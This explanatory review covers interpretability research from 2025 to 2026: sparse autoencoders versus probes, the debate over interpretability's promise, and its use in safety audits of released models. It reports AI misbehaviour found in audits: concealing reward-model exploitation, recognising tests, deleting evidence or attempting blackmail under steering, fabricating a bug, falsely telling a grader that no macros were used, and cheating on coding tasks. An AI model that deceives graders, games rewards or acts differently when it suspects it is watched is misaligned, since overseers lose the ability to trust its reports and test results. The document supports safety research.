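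The team's new directions were also interpretability research, so accounts that described this as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability as a whole were wrong. The team listed comparing a model's internals before and after further training, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It also kept working on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists six authors for the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper, all of whom had also signed the March post.

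The four studies behind the decision were not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who were on DeepMind's team, also worked on the study of 113 datasets, and Conmy worked on the unlearning study. All four studies relied at least partly on Gemma Scope, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected them all, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. However, people who had spent a year or more building SAEs were reporting that SAEs lost to the baselines, and their bias would presumably have favored SAEs.

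### Why a good SAE might lose

Smith and colleagues listed several reasons why their prediction might have failed, only some of which would be problems with the SAE, so their conclusion was more careful than "SAEs don't work".

The first is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, because what counts as harmful depends on the values of whoever labelled the data. Even an SAE that had found every concept in the model might then need hundreds of latents to reproduce the labels. That would still be a problem for anyone who wants to use SAEs to find harmful intent, and it doesn't explain why a linear probe generalised so well.

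Another possibility is that the model does use a few simple concepts, but the SAE learned distorted versions of them or missed some. The loss in the reconstruction test and the latent for living rooms that worked only in English both support this. If this is the main problem, better training might solve it.

The latents may also represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. Nothing in particular stops a sparse probe from using the question-mark latent, for example. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea by asking a language model to rank latents by relevance and dropping the ones that looked spurious. This improved out-of-distribution performance on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the drop from moving to the new data. DeepMind's team guessed that all these explanations were partly true.

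A year later, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues found evidence that distorted latents are a large part of the problem. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), they created artificial data in which they knew the true concepts, and tested SAEs on new combinations of them. The SAEs did badly, and the directions of their latents were substantially wrong. Performance was still poor when they replaced the encoder with a slower method that works out, for each input separately, which latents best explain it. When they gave the slower method the true directions, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

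Their theory also implies that linear probes can fail. Suppose a model represents a million concepts in superposition and 100 are active at once. Recovering them takes about 920 activations with a suitable nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical layer has around 4,000. A linear probe may therefore work in training and fail on a new combination of concepts, even if the model represents every concept as a direction. DeepMind's dense probe evidently didn't have this problem with harmful intent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' alternative beat SAEs on all eight datasets they tried with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but they report that it beat a probe on the raw activations only for the much smaller Pythia-70M. Their explanation is plausible, but their method of learning directions stopped working when the number of concepts grew large.

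A more basic objection is that these tests measured the wrong thing. One commenter on the March post said the team started with a human concept and a set of labels, and a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for matching labels. The model might use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", and an SAE that found it would lose on the benchmark despite revealing more about the model. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. That is a better test of whether latents describe the model, but none of the four studies ran it.

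A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post similarly argued that even an ideal SAE might lose to simple baselines, because a task may depend on dozens of concepts, or on one that the model represents at a different layer. Someone replied that the results do mean little to people who only wanted SAEs for discovering unknown features. But if SAEs capture the model's concepts and not the ones people need, the reply continued, they are "substantially less useful for practical tasks". That seems right. Anyone who uses the argument about schmarmful intent to defend SAEs on the truth standard has to give up much of the claim that they are useful.

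Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought SAEs could be useful where nobody can collect the right labels. Marks and colleagues had worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They found the SAE latents related to gender and removed them, without needing any examples where guessing from gender would give the wrong profession. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also worked well on this task. Another commenter doubted that this situation would come up often in practice, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put that effort into collecting data.

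### What later comparisons found

SAE steering looks better now than it did in *AxBench*. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov closed most of the gap by choosing latents for their effect on the model's output. Researchers had usually chosen a latent by the text that activates it, but that text is a poor predictor of how turning up the latent changes the output. This would explain why Wu and colleagues' labelled examples helped with detection and not with steering.

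Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball", then steered with those latents. On several forums, the scores were about equal to the LoRA result in *AxBench* but still below prompting.

The comparison somewhat favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, so they tested only concepts already known to have a good latent, whereas a user needs a latent for whatever concept the job requires. They also took the LoRA score from *AxBench* without running LoRA on the new, simpler labels. Prompting improved on those labels, so LoRA might have improved too. They call their work a partial rebuttal, which is fair, and describe steering with latents as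 "controlled damage" that makes it less useful in a real product. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual statistical ways of choosing latents still missed the best ones, which suggests there is more improvement to come.

The clearest practical success for SAE probes comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Its 2025 *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that researchers from Goodfire and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, built to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers could train only on invented messages, but the detector had to work on real ones. SAE probes handled this change much better than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten put them into use.

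Goodfire's team was surprised, given the earlier results, and suggested three possible reasons for the difference. The shift from invented to real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests, Goodfire's SAE had fewer latents relative to the size of the layer, and much of the text was Japanese. On English text alone, the SAE probes did not perform best. A small language model fine-tuned for the task found exactly as many of the details as the SAE probes on the stricter of two measures and more on the looser one. Goodfire argues that probes are still attractive because a company can cheaply add new ones to a model it already runs, which is a reasonable argument for probes in general but a weaker one for SAEs.

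Progress on unlearning has been less visible. Farrell and colleagues recommended testing whether larger dictionaries help, and two years later *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examined dictionary size.

The most promising use for SAEs may be finding things that nobody knew to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers named the concept in advance, such as "detect basketball players" or "talk about the Golden Gate Bridge". They think SAEs do better when the concept is what researchers are trying to find. Suppose a newspaper wants to know why some headlines get more clicks. Researchers can run thousands of headlines through a model, find the latents that best predict clicks and have a language model describe what activates each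 one. This produces a list of hypotheses for the newspaper to test, which might include that readers like headlines about protests or headlines phrased as questions. A linear probe can predict the clicks but doesn't produce such a list.

Other researchers have taken this up. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes several uses of SAEs to generate hypotheses in social science, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, from a 2026 machine learning conference, uses SAE latents to compare, sort and search collections of text. These are real applications, but most use a language model to learn about data rather than to explain the model itself.

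Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the evidence well but not perfectly. The flaws in the grammar dataset and the AI-written texts were also unknown concepts, yet Kantamneni and colleagues could find them with ordinary probes. However, they had found both flaws with SAEs first, and that was considerably easier. They also doubted that the probes would work if the flaw were only the second or third most important pattern in the data, and suggested that SAEs might win a contest in which people had to do a lot of this kind of investigation in a short time.

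## Spring and summer 2025: the public dispute over interpretability's prospects

In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a far more hopeful view of the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had put researchers "on the right track" to understanding AI models, but that the models were improving faster than researchers' understanding of them. He wanted many more people to work on the problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in May that the field deserved fewer resources.

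### Amodei's scan and its deadlines

Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup that would very likely find many kinds of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan the model, treat it with further training and scan it again, as doctors do with patients.

Amodei warns in a footnote that a model trained to produce good scans may learn to do so while keeping the problems the scan is meant to detect. He therefore recommends keeping the scan out of training. He also warns against using it too often while developing one model, because each time developers change the training in response to a result, a little information about the test leaks into the model. So developers can't repeat the cycle of scanning and treating as freely as the medical comparison implies.

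In the essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be years before the finished scan.

The 2027 date is a target rather than a forecast, and it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met it. Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so researchers who found 20 couldn't tell whether they had found most of them. They could plant faults and count how many the tools find, but naturally occurring faults might be harder to find.

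Amodei's evidence was mostly scientific. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, Anthropic would have found about 3% of the concepts. This is probably too high, because about two thirds of the latents in the dictionary behind the 30 million figure were dead.

Amodei was more excited about circuits. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, and a circuit combines this with "capital" to produce Austin. Researchers had found only a few such circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. He admitted that "there's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

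The evidence closest to practical use came from an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Nanda later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a team with an SAE had won. Its only member in New York finished before the others, on the Pacific coast, had started. The others then formed a separate team and did less well, so skill or luck probably mattered as well as the tool.

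Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He asked governments for "light-touch" rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He didn't want a law requiring such tests, because nobody yet knew what it should specify. He also wanted controls on exports of AI chips to China, arguing that a lead of one or two years would let democracies use some of that time to get interpretability ready.

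The last request would give interpretability more time only if companies used their lead to slow down instead of building stronger models. Amodei doubted they would. In another footnote, he compared fighting the market in this way to stopping a freight train with your toe.

By early December 2026, Anthropic had apparently neither declared the 2027 goal met nor dropped it, and the five-to-ten-year bet still had years left. The company was not writing as if it could already detect most problems reliably. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. In December, Lindsey described a growing need for forensic investigations, after Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Such investigations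 are useful, but a scan is meant to find the tendency before the model acts on it.

Amodei's requests had changed much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) names several things that determine whether developers lose control of a model, including how well they can look inside it, how carefully they train it and whether they are willing to hold it back. The essay also proposes five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include evaluators embedded in AI companies and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and they go far beyond light-touch disclosure. Amodei no longer seems to expect interpretability to keep up with AI at full speed,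 though that doesn't mean he has lost faith in it.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the field's history as a series of methods that excited people and then disappointed them. They start with feature visualisation, which dates from 2015 and produces images showing what activates a neuron in an image classifier. They say that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that the images are often too strange to interpret unless somebody picks the best ones. The picture they use comes from a paper whose title is a milder criticism, that natural images explain the activations better. Doing worse than that baseline doesn't make feature visualisation worthless.

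Their case against saliency maps is the randomisation test mentioned earlier, which is damning for any technique that fails it. But their example shows only Guided Backpropagation failing, which doesn't establish that every technique does.

In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. They found a convincing pattern, but it vanished when they switched to another dataset. Anyone who labelled the neuron from a single dataset would have been misled, as with the "living room" latent that didn't activate on the French phrase. This problem isn't limited to neurons. A direction that seems to represent honesty in one dataset could represent something else in another.

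Hendrycks and Hiscott then discuss how much work interpretability takes. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that seemed to perform one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. This example supports their doubts about scale better than any finding in a small model could, but it mainly counts against doing the work by hand, which Amodei hopes to automate.

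Hendrycks and Hiscott correctly report the last example, DeepMind's SAE result from March 2025. The baseline that beat the SAEs was a linear probe on all of a layer's activations, which is very close to what they recommend instead of mechanistic interpretability. The result therefore supports their alternative as well as their criticism.

The list contains only failures. It leaves out induction heads and the planted-fault exercise, which Amodei had cited a month earlier. The list shows that researchers' excitement is a poor guide to which methods will last, but it can't show that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", because a list of failures from almost any science would look similar.

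### Are neural networks too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think people should have expected these failures because an AI model is a complex system, with a huge number of parts that influence each other weakly and nonlinearly. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices either, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

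They also argue that any explanation of a leading model short enough for a person to grasp must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, somebody could presumably build a model about a billion times smaller that did the same. A short explanation will tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

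This is a good argument against complete short explanations, but it doesn't rule out partial ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about research led by Andy Arditi, whom he had mentored. It found that a model represents refusal as a single direction. In a layer with 4,000 activations, that direction is a list of 4,000 numbers, or 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. The direction is useful for predicting whether the model will refuse a request, even though it doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the model.

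An explanation can also be useful when it is too large for anyone to hold in their head. A developer could keep it as a reference work on the model and look up only the part that bears on a particular fault. The 200,000 pages Greenblatt estimates would be too many for a person to read, but an AI system could perhaps search them. The developer would then have to trust that system, which is a serious but separate problem.

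The comparisons with other sciences are less helpful than they look. When Wiblin put a similar objection to him, Nanda answered that cells are tiny and bodies are large, yet chemotherapy works by targeting cells that divide quickly. He also thought networks differ importantly from physical systems, because a model sometimes has a direction for something as abstract as the economic forces in wartime Britain, while no atom corresponds to those forces. He conceded that the field had fixated on one level of description, and he no longer trusted himself to predict which level would be best.

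The point about rare cases is harder to answer. In Nanda's own example, a model has to name the sport Michael Jordan plays. It looks up the fact, but it probably also has a tendency to say "basketball" after the word "Jordan", another to name common sports, and many more. An explanation that covers only the lookup will usually predict the model's output correctly, but it will fail on an input where one of the other tendencies determines the output.

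A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this by running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covered. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction could carry extra information in the exact strengths of its latents, so researchers could think they understood more than they did. Complexity is thus a strong reason to doubt guarantees, though only a weak one to doubt that partial explanations can help.

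### Does the top-down alternative escape the problem?

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks works on himself. It starts from high-level traits such as honesty, and they report using it to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and unable to recall dangerous knowledge. They also note that removing entire layers often leaves a model's overall behaviour largely intact, which suggests to them that individual components reveal less than how those components are organised.

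GPT-2 small provides some support for this. Switching off its name mover heads had little effect because other heads took over. But Wang and colleagues discovered these backup heads by studying components, so the redundancy made the low-level work harder but not pointless. Removing a layer may also change a model's behaviour in rare cases even if its overall behaviour survives.

The argument about size applies at least as strongly to top-down methods. If short descriptions lose rare cases, a single direction for honesty should lose more of them than a circuit does, because it is an even shorter description. Nanda expects researchers to find only noisy approximations of a model's concepts. The refusal direction they find, for example, may be the true one "plus a bunch of jitter", which is good enough to predict refusals but not for very precise work.

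Removing dangerous knowledge is even harder to verify. Nanda explained why with an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But the edit could have added the new fact so strongly that it overrode the old one. Later researchers found signs of this. When a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Nanda thinks much of what researchers call unlearning is really "knowledge suppression", which anyone with full control of a model can undo fairly easily. He wasn't specifically criticising Hendrycks's methods, but any claim that they make a model unlearn something needs to pass the same test.

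Top-down researchers can reply that they never promised a full account. They want to change one trait and check the result, and complexity doesn't rule that out. A researcher who wants to explain one circuit can make the same argument, so the choice between the two approaches has to depend on how well each has worked. In early 2025, simple directions and probes had the better record at detection, but in *AxBench* an ordinary prompt steered models better than either approach.

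### Nanda's middle position

Nanda published his post on 5 May 2025, ten days before the article in AI Frontiers. He had meant to refute the claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but noticed that Amodei hadn't quite said this and edited the post to say so. He still disagreed with the more modest claim that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though he had once believed both claims.

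Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubted that any current method could achieve this for an AI far more intelligent than people. One reason is that an auditor has to prove that a model contains no deceptive circuits, and however many harmless ones the auditor finds, a deceptive one could be among those that nobody has examined. Superposition and errors in the tools make this harder. He left one large exception, because he didn't feel able to predict what thousands of AI researchers might discover.

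He thought that judging a model only by its outputs had equally deep problems, since models can already detect when people are testing them. So he recommended combining methods such as reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps for it, questioning many copies and comparing their answers, and inspecting its activations. He would include interpretability as one layer of protection, but probably wouldn't build it first.

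Another check helps less if it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose each of three checks catches 80% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the models, so together they catch 99.2%, which is still short of 99.9%. If they all miss the same models, they still miss 20%. Interpretability is valuable here mainly because its errors may differ from those of someone who reads the outputs.

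Commenters gave two reasons to think they will differ. One observed that companies put great effort into training chatbots to sound friendly, so a commercial model's outputs may be less honest than its internals. Another, who works on AI control, thought it reasonably likely that the most worrying AIs would reason in a form that people can't read. But this commenter had also been dismayed for years by "unreasonable levels of emphasis" on interpretability, partly because evidence from inside a model might not convince other people that the model was deceptive.

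In July, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he now expected interpretability to be a "medium big deal". He had several reasons for giving up on full understanding. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for. He hadn't expected, for example, that a network would do addition with waves. Researchers also lack a way to check their answers, because nobody can be sure whether a model lied or was merely wrong. And they fool themselves easily, as Nanda illustrated with one of his own papers, in which the evidence had seemed very good but later work found mistakes.

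Nanda was more hopeful about the modest version, saying that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". He was particularly encouraged by probes, which take little enough compute to run on every request. In his team's tests, jailbroken models answered harmful requests but still represented them internally as harmful, so a probe could catch requests the models had failed to refuse. But he warned that attackers had had little chance to try to fool such probes. When introducing the episode, Wiblin mentions detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, but as an illustration of muddling through, not a result Nanda had measured.

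### Potts's replies, and what the sides disagree about

Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) in August for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organised. In it, he went through the objections he heard most often. To the claim that networks are too complex to explain, he replied that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on explaining. Determinism helps because researchers can repeat any experiment exactly. Having built the system helps less, since developers design the training and not the mechanisms it produces. Biologists also don't promise to predict everything an organism will do.

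Potts answered the claim that interpretability hasn't improved AI with examples. In 2013, two researchers found a better image classifier by using a new attribution method, which traces a network's output back to parts of an image. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which work differently from most language models. Researchers who studied how models represent word order found ways for them to handle much longer texts. These are improvements in capability rather than safety, and Segerie had worried in 2023 that interpretability would benefit capabilities first.

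Potts largely agreed with the critics on safety, writing, "I still don't have a success story to point to here". His example was a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, worked out the causes without any formal method and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody analysed the model's circuits to do this.

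Nanda had said in July that there were "several examples of interpretability doing genuinely real-world useful things". He and Potts could probably agree on what happened in each case, but they use different standards for usefulness. Nanda counts a planted goal that a team found quickly and a probe that worked in tests, while Potts was asking for a problem in a deployed model that interpretability had helped to solve. Hendrycks and Hiscott's factual claim about returns also depends on what counts as a return. It is false if either of Nanda's examples counts, and much closer to true if only the kind Potts asked for does.

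Differing definitions of mechanistic interpretability complicate both the criticism and the defense of the field. Nanda defines it as "using the internals of a model to understand it", which would include much of representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott favor. On that definition, they want the field to change its methods more than they want it to shrink. Potts, who is defending interpretability in general, uses an even broader definition when he counts informal studies of attention among its successes. His 2013 example is closely related to the saliency maps that Hendrycks and Hiscott list as failures.

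Even if everyone used the words in the same way, they would still disagree about timing. Amodei expected a reliable scan by 2035 at the latest. Nanda saw no path to one without a major breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers. Hendrycks and Hiscott advised planning as if the mechanistic approach would never work, though they didn't want all research on it to stop. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing eventually.

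## 2025 and 2026: interpretability in safety audits of released models

The planted-fault exercise that Amodei cited was practice for a real safety audit. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported it in March 2025, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Anthropic has since used interpretability to audit several models before release and to investigate real attacks by its models. These uses are the best evidence that the field's results have begun to catch up with its growth.

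### The hidden-objective audit

The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, did whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a second network that grades a chatbot's answers during training, and it may favour things that no user wants. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused the model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and describe how Anthropic trained it to do this. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, including favouring chocolate in recipes and penalising advice to see a doctor. It then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

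An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe still has to find the cause, which is that the model has learned about these biases and exploits them.

Four teams tried to find the model's hidden objective. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This doesn't show what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Nanda's remark that a team with an SAE won quickly doesn't show it either, for the same reason.

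In later experiments, Anthropic gave the audit to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the data for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version with an SAE trained on general text. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but the agents didn't find one for reward-model bias, and SAEs didn't reliably improve the agents' success rate, whatever other tools they had. Agents that could use plain search on only the first-stage data typed in "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could search everything did worse because they mostly looked in the data from later training.

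A developer has its own training data, so searching that data is a fair baseline. But the data may not include a document that names a real fault, and then an auditor would need another method.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests

Six months later, Anthropic's researchers faced a problem that nobody had planted. One of the company's tests consists of 100 invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan may uncover its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the new model misbehaved in none of the 100 situations, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

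The model might suspect a test without saying so, so Anthropic could not rely on ignoring the answers that mentioned a test and scoring the rest. The interpretability researchers therefore tried to find out what the model would do if its suspicion were weaker.

They trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On the 100 situations, the latent whose average activation rose most responded to false statements and fabricated terms, and the team labelled it "fake or suspicious content". Latents for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose on some of the tests.

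The team assembled 14 directions that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE latents. Four of these came from this comparison, and the researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by checking which latents were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." The researchers then reran the test while steering the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

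Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. Steering against some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of situations, though the rate for most directions was between 0% and 5%. As a control, the team steered with ten random latents at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. This is evidence against the explanation that any strong disturbance makes a model behave badly.

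The roughly 8% figure is therefore the worst of 14 results, not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same situations without steering. On a test about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few per cent, while Sonnet 4's was over 40%. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. Awareness of tests seems to explain some, but not all, of the improvement over Sonnet 4. The news site Transformer also warned readers, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, not to conclude that the model was secretly misaligned.

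Nanda and colleagues concluded that the SAE's latents hadn't beaten the directions from pairs of prompts. Anthropic didn't rank the two kinds when it presented the results, and it scaled them differently, so nobody can compare them exactly. In longer conversations with an AI auditor, the latent for fake content and the direction from the pair about fictional scenarios each caused several sorts of worrying behaviour. A pair of prompts takes far fewer resources to produce than an SAE, so if the two steer equally well, the prompts are the better tool for steering. The SAE's advantage came earlier, when it pointed to a change during training that the researchers hadn't specified in advance.

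It is less certain why steering worked. When steering made the model delete the incriminating files, the model didn't reason aloud about the deletion, which is unusual, so steering may partly have impaired its reasoning. The directions could also mix awareness of tests with ethical concepts, although nothing in the prompts or the latents' examples suggests this. The team also examined 1,000 answers from an unsteered earlier version of the model. In answers that didn't mention a test, the four latents from the comparison predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

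Anthropic released the model and described it as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. In response to the finding, the company called for more realistic tests and recommended that audits of a model's internals become standard before release. The finding changed how much confidence the tests deserved, which matters to a safety decision even if the decision stays the same. The problem persisted. In a later system card, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors and that its activations appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

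### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have to choose which directions to try when they steer a model. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team published two methods that instead give an auditor words to read.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction that tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change in each activation affects the network's final activations, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. For example, if raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "fake" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps the activation's usual effect on what the model produces.

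For a layer's activations h, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here J is the table of average slopes, norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The auditor reads the highest-ranking tokens.

The researchers again studied test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, using the lens on a scenario in which the model reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Early in the prompt, "fake" and "fictional" ranked highly. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the share of answers that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 trials (7%). In the large majority of trials, the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail was wrong. The result agrees well with the earlier steering experiment,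 although the same company ran both on the same model.

The lens also produced striking examples in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Panic" ranked highly at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" ranked highly at the word "add", before it had written anything about deception. But the auditors could see from the transcript that the model had fabricated a bug, so they learned more from the lens about when the plan formed than about whether something was wrong.

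The method would be more valuable if it worked on answers that look innocent. The researchers tried this with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, asking it for an ordinary function to check credit-card numbers. As the model began to answer, "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked highly in its word list, whereas a normal model's list included "code" and "request". Across 40 coding prompts, the normal model's lists contained essentially no words about deception.

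However, these words were already common in a version of the model that had been trained on documents about cheating but hadn't yet practised it. A model trained on a lot of text about cheating might therefore set off a false alarm even if it wouldn't cheat. Templeton and colleagues had warned of much the same problem with latents for betrayal.

The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and the researchers accept that it might miss well-practised misbehaviour. Some text positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, which Anthropic addressed with an improved version in October 2026. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model, so the basic method doesn't depend on access to Claude. It is less clear whether the method beats a simple baseline. One commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic had requested,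 wrote that the lens doesn't hallucinate but is "not yet proven better than word counter".

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of them. The other copy, cut off at the layer under study, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

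loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the real list of activations and ĥ the rebuilt one. The NLAs in the study accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs degenerated into garbled text while their reconstruction improved. The team prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The style of those summaries persists, which may be part of why an NLA's descriptions sound like reports of thoughts.

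The strongest evidence for the method comes from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

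This is close to the success story Potts had asked for. Interpretability suggested the hypothesis, other evidence confirmed it, and a developer can correct bad training data. It falls short mainly because the fault appeared in versions that Anthropic hadn't released, and answering in Russian isn't very dangerous.

In another case from the same audit, the team rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE latents cause a particular output. A latent for "ends in 91", from the model's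 own calculation, outweighed one for "ends in 92", from the tool.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced a more worrying example. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader, but the model's written output never mentioned a trick.

To test whether descriptions of this kind reflect something that affects behaviour, the team gave Opus 4.6 a simpler task. The user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction implied that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers took the NLA's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two made it give odd numbers much more often, and worked better than steering with a random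 direction. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

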